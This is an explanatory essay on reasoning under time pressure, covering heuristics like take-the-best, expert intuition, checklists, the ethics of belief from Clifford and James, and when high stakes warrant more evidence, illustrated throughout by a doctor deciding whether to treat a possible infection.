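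They persistently explored routes in the order they would travel them, which the best strategy did not require, but this hurt their results only slightly. The experiments' bigger limitation is that the webs were small and nothing unexpected could happen. When surprises are common, planning every step before setting out may be wasteful, and these experiments could not test whether people would realize that.

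Two 2026 studies examine similar questions in reasoning models, AI systems that write out long chains of steps before answering. In *Are More Tokens Rational?*, Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026) gave models puzzles in which two of several variables determined an outcome. The models mostly tested pairs one by one when there were few variables, but shifted towards using each observation to rule out several pairs at once when there were many. They did so although nobody had explicitly rewarded them for saving effort.

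*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared how long people and models worked on the same problems. Problems that took people longer generally took the models longer too. But on a given visual puzzle, people spent about a quarter longer when they succeeded than when they failed, while the models tended to spend longer when they failed. One explanation is that people often give up early when they see no way forward, whereas the models keep going. A test of intuitive reasoning showed a similar contrast. In a third task, on relations between things, the pattern was less clear, and each model made only five to eight mistakes. The models were open-weight systems from 2025, and newer ones may be better at recognizing when to give up.

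## When do quick rules do as well as careful analysis?

Someone who can't think for long can still decide sensibly by using a heuristic, a simple decision rule that ignores some of the available information. Heuristics save effort, often with little loss of accuracy. In some situations they are also more accurate than a full analysis, which would be a reason to use them even with plenty of time.

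### Satisficing and take-the-best

Suppose a doctor has to move a patient to another hospital and can phone three, in the order listed here. The hospitals are invented.

| | Free intensive-care bed | Specialist on duty | Under 30 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | No | Yes | Yes |
| East | Yes | No | Yes |
| West | Yes | Yes | No |

To satisfice, the doctor first decides what would be acceptable, such as any hospital with a free bed. She phones North, which has none, then East, which has one, and sends the patient there without phoning West. If none of the three had a bed, she would have to accept something less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by the economist Reinhard Selten in which people raise or lower their acceptable levels according to what proves possible. Satisficing makes most sense when looking at another option takes time. It is harder to defend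 when a better option is already known, as when a traveller takes the worse of two hotel rooms at the same price.

In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996), the psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two options ranks higher on something you can't observe directly. The doctor might use it to judge which of two hospitals gives the patient a better chance of survival. She relies on cues, which are facts that make one answer more likely. A cue's validity is how often it points to the right answer when it differs between the two options. Suppose the validity is 90% for a free bed, 80% for a specialist on duty and 60% for a short journey.

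To compare East and West, the doctor starts with the most valid cue. Both hospitals have a bed, so she moves on to the next cue. Only West has a specialist, so she chooses West without considering that East is closer.

Take-the-best can give exactly the same answers as weighing all the cues. If the three cues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, the weaker cues can never outweigh a stronger one, because 2 and 1 add up to only 3. If the weights are 4, 3 and 2, the two weaker cues together can outweigh the strongest, so take-the-best will sometimes give a different answer.

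### How much accuracy do quick rules give up?

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, used a computer simulation to compare ten rules for choosing between options. Each option had a score on each of several attributes, and each attribute had a weight. The most thorough rule multiplies every score by its weight and adds up the results. Payne and his colleagues measured effort by counting elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and accuracy on a scale where a random choice scores 0 and the weighted sum scores 1.

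Without a time limit, the weighted sum took 160 steps on average. Choosing the option that was best on the most important attribute took only 60 steps, and its accuracy was 0.90 when the weights were very unequal but 0.69 when they were similar. Adding up the scores without weights took 85 steps, and its accuracy was 0.67 with unequal weights and 0.89 with similar ones. Either shortcut could therefore keep about 90% of the accuracy for roughly half the effort or less, but only when the weights suited it.

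The results changed when the computer had to stop after a fixed number of steps and choose based on what it had done so far.

| Accuracy | Similar weights, 150 steps | Similar weights, 50 steps | Unequal weights, 150 steps | Unequal weights, 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Sum without weights | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Best on the most important attribute | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
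| Eliminate options below a cutoff, one attribute at a time | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Satisficing | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

With only 50 steps, the weighted sum did little better than guessing, because time usually ran out before the computer had looked at every option. Payne and colleagues conclude that under severe time pressure it is important to learn at least something about every option quickly. Satisficing took the fewest steps (49 without a limit) but did badly throughout. It suits options that turn up one at a time better than a list you already have. The table's figures come from sets that could include an option worse than another in every respect. Without such options, satisficing was hardly better than choosing at random, and the unweighted sum also did much worse.

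They then tested whether people adapt in the same way. Sixteen Duke University students made 40 choices between gambles with prizes of up to $9.99. Boxes on a screen hid the chances and prizes, and each box opened when the student moved the mouse over it. For half the choices, the students had only 15 seconds. In earlier trials without a time limit, people had taken about 50 seconds.

Under time pressure, the students opened fewer boxes (17 instead of 35 on average), spent less time on each, and gave more of their attention to the most likely outcome. They also tended to compare the gambles one outcome at a time instead of studying one gamble after another, but this change was small. In the first half of the session, their accuracy was 0.33 under time pressure and 0.63 without it. In the second half it was 0.63 and 0.61, so practice had removed the disadvantage. Another ten students, who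 had 25 seconds, mostly worked faster without changing their method.

Unlike these students, the doctor with the possibly infected patient has no deadline, but loses points for every hour of delay. *When time is money* finds that choosing by the most important attribute is a very attractive method under this kind of pressure too. People generally adapted to the penalty for delay, though not always successfully.

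### Why ignoring information can improve a prediction

In the simulation by Payne and colleagues, no rule could beat the weighted sum, because its answers defined what was correct. In real predictions, you don't know the right weights and have to estimate them from past cases.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best on the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. They used all 3,403 pairs of the 83 cities with more than 100,000 people, and nine cues, such as whether a city had a football team in the top league. They simulated people who had heard of some of the cities and knew some of the facts about them. If a simulated person had heard of only one city in a pair, take-the-best chose that one.

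Averaged over all levels of knowledge, take-the-best was right 65.8% of the time. Multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weights the cues to best fit the data, was right 65.7% of the time. Take-the-best looked up about 6 pieces of information per pair, while the other methods used all 20. Two other formulas were right only about 62% of the time, because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over one she knew. When Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the rule about familiar cities to those formulas, the gap disappeared.

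This shows that take-the-best can save a lot of searching without losing accuracy. But it is weak evidence that ignoring information improves predictions, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the cues' validity from the same cities they used in the test. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published a better test, using 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

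| Method | Cues used, out of an average of 7.7 | Correct on the cases used for fitting | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting cues for and against, with equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the best method for describing cases it had already used and the worst of the three at predicting new ones.

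The usual explanation divides a method's expected squared error into three parts that add up to the total: the square of its bias, its variance, and random variation that no method could predict. Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average, over all the samples of past cases it might have used. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another.

Suppose you want to estimate the average length of stay at a local hospital. The true figure, which you don't know, is 12 days, and the national average is 10. Individual stays have a standard deviation of 6 days, and you have records for only four of the hospital's patients. The variance of their average stay is 6² / 4 = 9.

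| Estimate | Bias squared | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| National average | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Average of the four local patients | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Halfway between the two | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

Ignoring the local records would give a better estimate than relying on them alone, even though they are the only evidence about the hospital you care about. With nine patients the two estimates would be equally good, and with more than nine the local average would be better.

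Take-the-best resembles the national average here. It has some bias because it ignores every cue after the deciding one. But its variance is low because it only has to learn the order of the cues, and which way each one points, from past cases. Regression has to estimate a separate weight for every cue, and in a small sample some of those weights reflect chance. This doesn't carry over exactly to choosing between two cities, because the simple sum holds for squared errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that bias and variance combine differently when an answer is just right or wrong.

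### Giving a cue less weight instead of none

The estimate halfway between the national and local averages was better than either. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) make a similar point about heuristics in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. They prove that take-the-best and tallying (counting the cues in favour of each option) give the same answers as a Bayesian method that starts with such a strong assumption about how much each cue matters that no amount of data could change it. By weakening the assumption step by step, they produced a range of methods with the heuristics at one end and ordinary regression at the other. They report that the methods in between did best in all their simulations.

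These results undermine the claim that ignoring information is best for accuracy. If thinking took no time or effort, it would be better to use every cue but be cautious about the weights. *Robust priors for regularized regression* turns this into a practical technique. It first fits a heuristic to the data, then runs a regression that pulls the weights towards the heuristic's answer. The strength of the pull is adjustable.

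This also removes an apparent conflict with the theorem that free information cannot lower expected utility. The theorem assumes that a person responds correctly to what she learns. Someone who fits a regression to a handful of cases treats chance features of those cases as lasting patterns, so extra cues can make her predictions worse.

Take-the-best also requires more effort than it seems to. You have to know in advance which cues are most valid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the usual counts leave out the effort of learning and ranking them. It also reports that Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues found in 2003 that standard machine-learning methods, which the original contests had left out, did just as well. They added that looking up fewer cues saves time only if the mind handles them one after another. If it can process many cues at once, as it does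 in recognizing a face, looking up fewer may save little time.

So the case for ignoring information depends mostly on effort and time. It is strongest when someone has already worked out which cues matter.

### When can you trust an expert's quick judgment?

Experienced people often decide quickly without following any rule they could state. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 fire commanders, who had 23 years' experience on average, about difficult fires they had handled. In more than 80% of the 156 decisions the researchers examined, the commander recognized the situation as a familiar type and knew at once what is usually done about it. Fewer than 12% showed any sign that the commander had compared options side by side.

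Klein found that a commander typically imagines carrying out the first plan that occurs to him. If it seems likely to work, he acts. If he foresees a problem, he changes the plan or moves on to the next one. This is a form of satisficing, and it works quickly because experience tends to supply a good option first.

The interviews show how fire commanders remember making decisions, which may differ from how they actually made them. They also can't show that the decisions were better than careful comparison would have produced, since nobody tried both methods at the same fire.

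Other psychologists had been more critical of experts. In the 1950s Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions with statistical ones, and found that the statistical predictions did better. Robyn Dawes found in 1979 that even crude formulas beat clinical intuition. One of his formulas predicted whether couples were happily married by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Two of the 30 happy couples argued more often than they made love, as did all 12 unhappy couples.

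Daniel Kahneman, best known for his work on errors of judgment, spent several years working with Klein to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a quick judgment. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had a long time to learn those signs through practice with prompt, clear feedback.

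Firefighting meets the first condition because fires follow physical laws, and the second because a commander soon sees whether his plan is working. Nursing in intensive-care units for newborns can also meet both, and some nurses have recognized dangerous infections before blood tests showed them. Picking individual shares and forecasting politics years ahead don't meet both conditions, because the signs are too unreliable for practice to help. An environment can be regular even if single events in it are unpredictable. Poker players can't know which card will come next, but the odds are stable and a skilled player learns them.

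Kahneman and Klein agreed that an expert's confidence is not a good guide, since people can feel equally sure whether or not the two conditions hold. Feedback can also mislead. They cite an early twentieth-century physician who thought he could tell which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by examining their tongues without washing his hands in between.

The doctor's first impression that there is a 0.4 chance of infection deserves some trust if she has seen many similar patients and found out what was wrong with them. If she works in an emergency department and doesn't hear what happened to the patients she sends to other wards, she may have learned much less from twenty years of experience than she thinks.

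### Rules made in advance

People who know they will have to decide in a hurry can do the analysis beforehand. Hospitals write treatment protocols, airlines write checklists, and armies set trigger points, which are events that call for an agreed response. Whoever has to act then only needs to recognize the situation and follow the rule.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein describe a quick rule that the statistician Leo Breiman and his colleagues developed to sort heart-attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions. A patient with very low blood pressure is at high risk. Otherwise, a patient aged 62 or younger is at low risk, and an older patient is at high risk only if his heart is beating too fast. The rule was more accurate than standard statistical methods that used up to 19 variables. It is quick to use because the researchers had already compared many possible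 questions on past patients.

A rule made in advance can beat a better analysis that takes longer. In the earlier example, a doctor who works through a patient's chart will find that the probability of infection is either 0.1 or 0.7, each equally likely. The full calculation raises her expected score from 90 to 93, but each hour it takes lowers that score by 1.75 points. With a hospital checklist that takes almost no time, she might identify the correct probability in nine cases out of ten.

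| True probability of infection | Checklist is right | Checklist is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Gives the drug: 90 | Withholds it: 72 | 88.2 |
| 0.1 | Withholds it: 96 | Gives the drug: 90 | 95.4 |

Her expected score is 91.8 if she uses the checklist and 91.25 if she spends an hour on the full calculation. The full calculation is better only if it takes less than about 41 minutes.

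Evidence on checklists from real hospitals is mixed. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a 19-item safety checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that the death rate after surgery at 101 Ontario hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% when they adopted checklists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither study had a control group of hospitals without the checklist. The Ontario hospitals were under government pressure to adopt it, and staff who merely tick the boxes may gain little from it.

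Trigger points can also protect people from their own judgment when it is worst, provided they stick to them. Climbers on Everest often agree on a time to turn back, however close they are to the top, because they know that exhaustion and lack of oxygen will make it hard to think clearly.

The main weakness of any rule made in advance is that the people who write it can't foresee every case. Suppose the doctor's protocol is to give the drug whenever the probability of infection is above 0.25, but a patient is allergic to the drug and would score 50 with it whether or not he was infected. An untreated infection scores 60, so he would be better off without the drug even if he certainly had the infection. The 0.25 threshold is based on the usual benefits and harms, so it doesn't apply to him.

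In January 2009 an Airbus struck a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost power in both engines. The pilots turned to the manufacturer's checklist for that emergency, which was written for failures at cruising height, where a crew would have far more time. They had completed only about a third of it when they landed on the Hudson River, three and a half minutes after the bird strike. The captain had started the backup power unit at once, although the checklist put that step much later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pilots deliberately used a simple rule based on the angle of their gaze to judge that they could not reach a runway, the same rule that baseball players use without thinking to catch a ball.

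All 155 people on board survived, partly because the pilots could tell which parts of the checklist didn't fit. That is a strong reason to let experienced people depart from a rule. But people who feel sure that their case is an exception are often wrong, so it is safest to let them depart from a rule when they can point to a specific fact it doesn't account for, such as a patient's allergy.

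## May you believe something before the evidence is complete?

A doctor who gives the drug whenever the probability of infection is above 0.25 will often treat patients she thinks are healthy. If the probability is 0.4, she acts as if her patient is infected without believing that he is. You may also believe something without acting as if it is true, as when you firmly believe that your house won't burn down this year but still insure it.

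Believing something outright means taking it to be true and treating the question as closed. By contrast, you can have a credence at any stage of an inquiry, and it can shift a little with every new piece of evidence. It is harder to say when you may believe something outright.

### Clifford's rule

The English mathematician William Clifford gave a strict answer in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), which he illustrated with the story of a shipowner about to send an old, poorly built ship to sea, full of emigrants. The owner doubts that the ship is safe, but an overhaul would be expensive. He tells himself that it has survived many voyages and that Providence will protect the families on board, and by the time it sails he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks, and he collects the insurance.

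Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the passengers' deaths, and says he would be just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because his evidence gave him no right to believe it was seaworthy. Clifford's general rule is that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

One objection is that the owner was wrong to send the ship, not to believe she was safe, since he could have felt certain and still had her inspected. Clifford agrees that he should have had her inspected, but adds that someone who is already convinced can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. He also thinks careless belief becomes a habit, and that careless believers encourage other people to lie to them.

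The point about fairness is a good reason to keep an open mind while there is still something to investigate, but it doesn't support a rule against every belief on thin evidence, since nobody will ever look further into many of those beliefs. The point about habit would cover them all, but Clifford gives no evidence that being careless about trivial things makes people careless about important ones.

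Clifford says that someone too busy to study a question should have "no time to believe" either. But he also says that we often have a duty to act on probabilities, because acting and watching the results produces evidence that may justify a belief later. So the doctor may treat her patient when the probability of infection is 0.4, as long as she doesn't talk herself into believing that he is infected. She also has a better reason to treat him than Clifford's, because treatment has the higher expected utility even if she learns nothing from it.

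The main gap in the rule is that Clifford doesn't say how much evidence is sufficient. He can't mean certainty, because he points out that even a burnt child's belief that fire will burn them again today goes beyond the child's experience.

### James's reply

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), replied that people who want to be right aim both to believe truths and to avoid errors. If you never believe anything, you avoid every error but miss every truth. James compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

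Philosophers including Kenny Easwaran and Kevin Dorst have since put this trade-off into numbers. Suppose that believing a truth gains you T points, believing a falsehood loses you E points, and having no belief scores 0. If your credence in a claim is p, believing it is worth p × T − (1 − p) × E on average. That is more than 0 when

p > E / (E + T).

This has the same form as the doctor's action threshold. Someone who thinks an error is four times as bad as a truth is good should believe a claim once her credence passes 0.8. If she thinks it is 99 times as bad, she should wait for 0.99. How much evidence is enough therefore depends on how much you mind being wrong, which James thought was a matter of feeling. But although the doctor's threshold for giving the drug is 0.25, a threshold for belief can't be below one half, because a lower one could require contradictory beliefs. If hers were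 0.35, she would have to believe both that her patient is infected (credence 0.4) and that he is healthy (0.6).

James also argued that we may sometimes believe without sufficient evidence. The choice must be "live", meaning that both options seem possible to you, "forced", meaning that you can't avoid choosing, and "momentous", meaning that the stakes are high and you won't get another chance, as when an explorer invites you to join an expedition to the North Pole. If reasoning and evidence also cannot, by the nature of the question, decide it, James says that our feelings may and must, because leaving it open carries the same risk of missing the truth. He was thinking mainly of religious faith. He compares the sceptic to a man who won't propose to a woman until he is sure she will be a perfect wife, and so loses her as surely as if he had married someone else.

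The condition about evidence greatly narrows this permission. It doesn't cover the shipowner, because an inspection would have answered his question. James says that in science we can almost always wait for the evidence, and that even in ordinary life, acting on a false belief is seldom better than having no belief at all.

The doctor's choice of treatment is live and momentous, and it is forced because each hour of delay worsens the patient's prospects. But a test could show whether he is infected, so evidence could settle the question. She also only has to choose a treatment, which she can do without believing that he is infected. James tended to equate action with belief, and wrote that being willing to act irrevocably is, in practice, belief. The doctor is a counterexample, because she gives a drug that she can't take back to a patient she thinks is probably healthy.

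James is more convincing about beliefs that help to make themselves true. If you refuse to be friendly until you have proof that someone likes you, they probably never will. A few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers because each passenger expects that if he resists, he will be shot before anyone helps him. If the passengers trusted one another, they would all resist, and nobody would try to rob trains. In both cases, waiting for the evidence prevents it from appearing. A passenger might succeed by resisting without believing that the others will follow, but it is harder to be convincingly friendly without believing that the other person likes you.

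### Do the stakes affect what you know?

Some philosophers hold that practical stakes affect whether you know something. Jason Stanley's *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005) develops an example from Keith DeRose. Hannah and her wife Sarah stop at their bank on a Friday afternoon to deposit their pay, but the queue is long. Hannah found the bank open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If it doesn't matter when they make the deposit, it seems right for her to say she knows the bank will be open tomorrow, and to go home.

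Now suppose a large bill is due, their account is almost empty, and missing Saturday would be a disaster. Sarah remarks that banks sometimes change their hours. Hannah now seems right to say she doesn't know the bank will be open, even though she remembers the same visit.

In 2002 Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath argued for taking such reactions at face value. Their premise was that if you know something, it is reasonable for you to act as if it is true. With the bill due, Hannah should join the queue, so it isn't reasonable for her to act as if the bank will be open. She therefore doesn't know that it will be. If she does know when nothing is at stake, two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know because one has more to lose. Fantl and McGrath argued for the same conclusion about justified belief.

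Their opponents reply that stakes change only which act is wise. Suppose Hannah is 98% sure in both versions that the bank will be open, and that she loses 1 point by queueing today.

| | Loss if the bank is closed tomorrow | Expected loss from going home | Loss from queueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing due | 5 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Bill due | 1,000 | 20 | 1 |

She should go home in the first case and queue in the second, and whether she knows plays no part in the calculation. On this view, you can know something and still have good reason to check it. Jessica Brown's example is a surgeon who examined a patient that morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one, but still checks the notes before cutting because removing the wrong kidney would be catastrophic. A nurse would naturally say that of course the surgeon knows which kidney it is.

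Evidence about how people use the word "know" is mixed. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), David Rose, Edouard Machery, Stephen Stich and colleagues gave versions of the bank story to people in many countries and found that raising the stakes made little difference to whether they thought the character knew. Ángel Pinillos had earlier asked people how many times a student must proofread an essay before he knows it has no typos, and they gave a higher number when more depended on it. But they may have been saying how many times he ought to check, rather than how many times he must check to know.

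The view that stakes affect knowledge also has an odd result when time runs out. Suppose Hannah, with the bill due, hesitates until the bank closes on Friday. She can no longer queue that day, so the only reasonable thing to do is come back on Saturday. Her high stakes no longer give a reason to deny that she knows the bank will be open then, so she seems to have gained knowledge by missing her chance to check. Defenders could insist that the lost option still counts, but they would have to explain why. It is simpler to hold that the bank's closing changes what Hannah should do but not her evidence.

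### Accepting something without believing it

Someone who has to act may want to reason from a fixed assumption instead of keeping track of a probability at every step. L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman both argued in 1992 that we can do this without believing the assumption. Cohen described belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, which we can't simply choose to have, whereas accepting a claim is a policy of using it as a premise, which we can adopt at will. A lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the purpose of defending him, whatever she privately thinks.

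In Bratman's example, he thinks a chair and a tall ladder are equally likely to be in good condition. He takes for granted that the chair is sound and sits down, but he checks the ladder before climbing it. He would want the same odds on a bet about either, so his credences are the same. The only difference is what he is willing to assume for a particular purpose. This explains much of what seemed puzzling about Hannah, who can assume that the bank will be open when little depends on it and refuse to assume it when a lot does, without changing her mind about how likely it is.

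Acceptance lets the doctor do most of what James wanted from belief. She can plan the afternoon's treatment on the assumption that her patient is infected, and drop the assumption when a test result arrives. The danger is that she will rely on the same assumption in other decisions. Suppose a second, harsher drug is worth giving only if the probability of infection is above 0.6. If she still assumes he is infected, she will give it, although her credence is only 0.4.

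### Which evidence should you follow up?

In the examples so far, the danger was believing too much. Friedman (2020), in *The Epistemic and the Zetetic*, discusses the beliefs we have to forgo to finish an inquiry. ("Zetetic" comes from a Greek verb for seeking.) She imagines that she is in the window business and needs to know by the end of the day how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she stands outside Grand Central Station and counts for an hour. During that hour she could learn a great deal about the people and traffic around her and work out many consequences of things she already knows, but then she would lose count.

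One plausible principle is that if you want to answer a question, you ought to do whatever is necessary to answer it. Another is that you may always believe what you have excellent evidence for. The first forbids Friedman from forming beliefs about the passers-by while she counts, but the second permits it. If the second principle also requires her to form those beliefs, she can't obey both.

The conflict arises only for people with limited powers. Friedman grants that a creature with much greater powers might count windows and take in everything else at once. If the ideal is to believe everything your evidence supports, a person who came to count windows gets closer to it by spending the hour people-watching instead, but she goes home without knowing how many windows there are. So a limited person can do worse at her task by moving closer to an ideal.

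Haziza (2023), in *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, reports that Friedman's solution is to give up the familiar principles about evidence and keep only norms of inquiry. Pettigrew thinks that neither kind of principle is true in general. In his version, Jane, a glazier, is counting the windows to bid for a lucrative contract. She overhears that Madison Avenue runs north-east to south-west, and she already knows that Park Avenue is parallel to it. She could work out which way Park Avenue runs, but she should keep counting. If she instead overhears someone describing a numb face, blurred vision and difficulty walking, she should stop counting and think, because the person may be having a stroke. Pettigrew would replace all these principles with the rule that one should do whatever has the highest expected utility, whether that is looking, thinking or something else.

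For this to work, thinking must have an expected gain, and Savage's bet on π showed that the standard theory gives it none. Pettigrew uses Ian Hacking's 1967 proposal to treat even logically impossible outcomes as open until you have ruled them out. He imagines Jonas, a beginner in logic, who wonders whether "if p, then if q then p" is true for all four combinations of truth values of p and q. For all Jonas knows, the sentence could be true or false in each combination. That makes 16 possible patterns, and the sentence is always true in only one of them, so Jonas starts with a credence of 1/16 that it is always true. Each combination he works out halves the number of patterns left, so his credence rises to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1.

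Hacking's theory seems to let people doubt even that it is either raining or not. Hacking answered that such truths are so easy to establish and so useful that not establishing them would be a bad choice.

Pettigrew's rule explains what Jane should think about. It doesn't show that a belief about Park Avenue would be unsupported, and one can argue that what she should think about never conflicted with what she has support for believing. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* treats norms of inquiry as practical. Thorstad agrees that no special norms of knowledge govern inquiry, and his examples include telling someone that looking into a conspiracy theory is a waste of time. In Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* and the discussion that follows it, Alexandra Peláez objects that someone who does look into the theory can still do it well or badly, for instance by ignoring counterevidence.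 Friedman thinks that a rule people must follow to gain knowledge has a good claim to be a rule about knowledge.

Someone working to a deadline doesn't need to settle that dispute. If the doctor has 12 minutes with a chart, she can skip the pages about an old knee injury. If she notices that the patient is allergic to the drug, she should stop and think about it, as Jane should about the stroke. But she would be making the shipowner's mistake if she used the shortage of time as an excuse to disregard a blood result that complicates her diagnosis.

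### Opinions in the middle of an inquiry

Sometimes a person already has the evidence that would answer her question but hasn't finished thinking about it. Staffel's *Suspension in Inquiry* describes Detective Fletcher, whose evidence already points to the gardener as the murderer, although she would need another couple of hours of thought to see this. DNA results are due tomorrow, so she stops for the night, undecided. This seems reasonable. But according to standard theories, a belief or credence is justified only if it fits your total evidence, and hers supports confidence that the gardener did it.

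We could excuse Fletcher by saying that she doesn't yet see what her evidence shows. But that would also excuse Detective Tupper, who jumps to a conclusion and overlooks evidence he has that undermines it. McGrath suggests distinguishing putting off judgment, which is an act, from being undecided, which is a state. Tomorrow's results give Fletcher a reason to put off judgment, but they don't justify her middling confidence in the meantime.

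Staffel's solution is to apply two standards. A "terminal" attitude is the conclusion of your reasoning, and it has to fit your total evidence. A "transitional" attitude is one you hold while you are still reasoning. It is rational for the time being, or "pro tem", if you reached it by a suitable method and it fits the evidence you have considered so far and the way you have considered it. Fletcher meets this standard, but a detective who thought only about horoscopes would not. Tupper has already drawn his conclusion, so the stricter standard applies to him, and he fails it.

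In *Credences and Suspended Judgments as Transitional Attitudes*, Staffel adds that credences and suspended judgment are appropriate at either stage, but belief only at the end. Her latest statement of the theory, *Unfinished Business* (2025), concentrates on complex reasoning, which need not move directly towards an answer, and draws on empirical research as well as philosophical argument.

The doctor from the earlier example has a chart with two sets of blood results. She reads one, which is reassuring, and lowers her credence that the patient is infected from 0.4 to 0.3 before someone calls her away. The whole chart supports either 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the second set, but 0.3 is the rational credence at this stage. Staffel says that people don't normally act on transitional attitudes but may have to when they are interrupted or run out of time. Since 0.3 is above the 0.25 threshold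 for treatment, the doctor should give the drug. She shouldn't record infection as her considered finding, and she should read the second set when she gets back.

A simpler theory would use one standard and say that thinking produces new evidence, so Fletcher doesn't have the evidence against the gardener until she makes the connection. Staffel objects that this leads to a regress. Suppose you must see that your evidence supports a conclusion before you can justifiably believe it, and that seeing this adds to your evidence. You must then see that the larger body of evidence supports the conclusion too, and so on. Pettigrew also treats thinking as a kind of learning, but Jonas only has to rule out possibilities, not check at each step that his whole evidence supports his conclusion, so the regress may not arise in Jonas's case.

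### How long may you take to respond?

In *Rational Delay*, Podgorski points out that even simple thinking takes time, so there is always a gap between getting a new reason and fully responding to it. If a rule of rationality required you to believe at every moment what your evidence supports at that moment, everyone would be irrational, however quickly they thought. Podgorski argues that the most natural ways to revise this rule, which connect your reasons at one time with your attitudes at another, also fail.

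No fixed time limit for responding to evidence suits every case. Five minutes is too long for a fire alarm and too short for a complicated chart. New evidence can also arrive before the limit is up. Suppose a doctor must become more confident that her patient is infected within five minutes of a positive test result, and after three minutes the laboratory phones to say that it mixed up the samples. The rule would still require her to become more confident, though she no longer has any reason to. Podgorski concludes that rational requirements apply fundamentally to processes that take time, such as deliberation, and not to states such as belief. How long you may take then depends on how long it takes to think the matter through properly.

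Some philosophers reply that a way of thinking is good only because it tends to produce good beliefs, so standards for belief are still more basic than standards for thinking. Even if they are right, someone partway through a sound process hasn't yet made a mistake.

Even when it's rational to take time to form a belief, that doesn't always justify waiting to act. When the doctor's imperfect test comes back positive, her credence should rise from 0.4 to 0.75, and she may need a few minutes to work that out. But both figures are above her action threshold, so she can order the drug before she finishes.

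## Do high stakes demand more evidence before acting?

People often say that a decision is too important to make without more evidence. Whether they are right depends on what else increases with the stakes.

### Multiplying the stakes

Suppose every score in the infection case were ten times as large. An infected patient would score 900 with the drug and 600 without it, a healthy patient would score 900 with it and 1,000 without it, and each hour of delay would lower an infected patient's score by 50 points. The drug's benefit would be 300 and its harm 100, so the action threshold would still be 100 / (100 + 300) = 0.25, because it depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit.

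The table shows what happens to the value of the imperfect test, which detects 90% of infections and clears 80% of healthy patients.

| | Original scores | Scores ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Value of an instant result | 3.6 | 36 |
| Average loss per hour of waiting | 1.8 | 18 |
| Longest wait worth accepting | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Worth having if it is instant but always costs 5 points? | No | Yes |

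If the burden of gathering evidence is fixed, as with a fee, higher stakes make gathering it more worthwhile. If the burden is delay, and the damage from delay grows in proportion to the stakes, the doctor should wait as long as before. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, points out that multiplying every entry in a table of utilities by the same positive number doesn't change the information it carries. So higher stakes matter only relative to something that hasn't grown with them. In the coin example, the best lead rises from 4 to 8 when a mistake becomes four times as bad, because each toss is no more trouble than before.

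A hospital choosing one treatment rule for a thousand patients has a thousand times as much at stake as a doctor treating one. It can spread the cost of a study over all of them, so it should be willing to pay for much better evidence. But if all thousand go untreated until the study is finished, the harm from waiting is also a thousand times as great.

Often only one of the possible mistakes becomes worse. Suppose an untreated infection is deadlier and scores 0 instead of 60, or the drug is harsher and its side effects lower every patient's score by 20 points instead of 10.

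| | Original case | Deadlier infection | Harsher drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action threshold | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Best choice without a test | Give the drug | Give the drug | Withhold it |
| Value of an instant result | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Longest wait worth accepting | 2 hours | 40 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes |

The stakes are higher in both new cases, but the doctor should wait longer only if the drug is harsher. If the infection is deadlier, a negative result is less useful, because withholding the drug from the few infected patients the test misses is much worse. A deadlier infection would probably also do its damage faster. If each hour of delay lost 15 points instead of 5, she should wait no more than about 13 minutes.

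High stakes are a good reason to wait for more evidence when the danger comes from acting and gathering the evidence takes few resources compared with the value of what it protects, but they are a reason to hurry when the danger comes from not acting.

### Should scientists weigh the cost of being wrong?

The doctor weighs the harm of a mistake because she has to choose a treatment. A scientist who announces that a drug is safe doesn't give it to anybody, but other people will act on the announcement.

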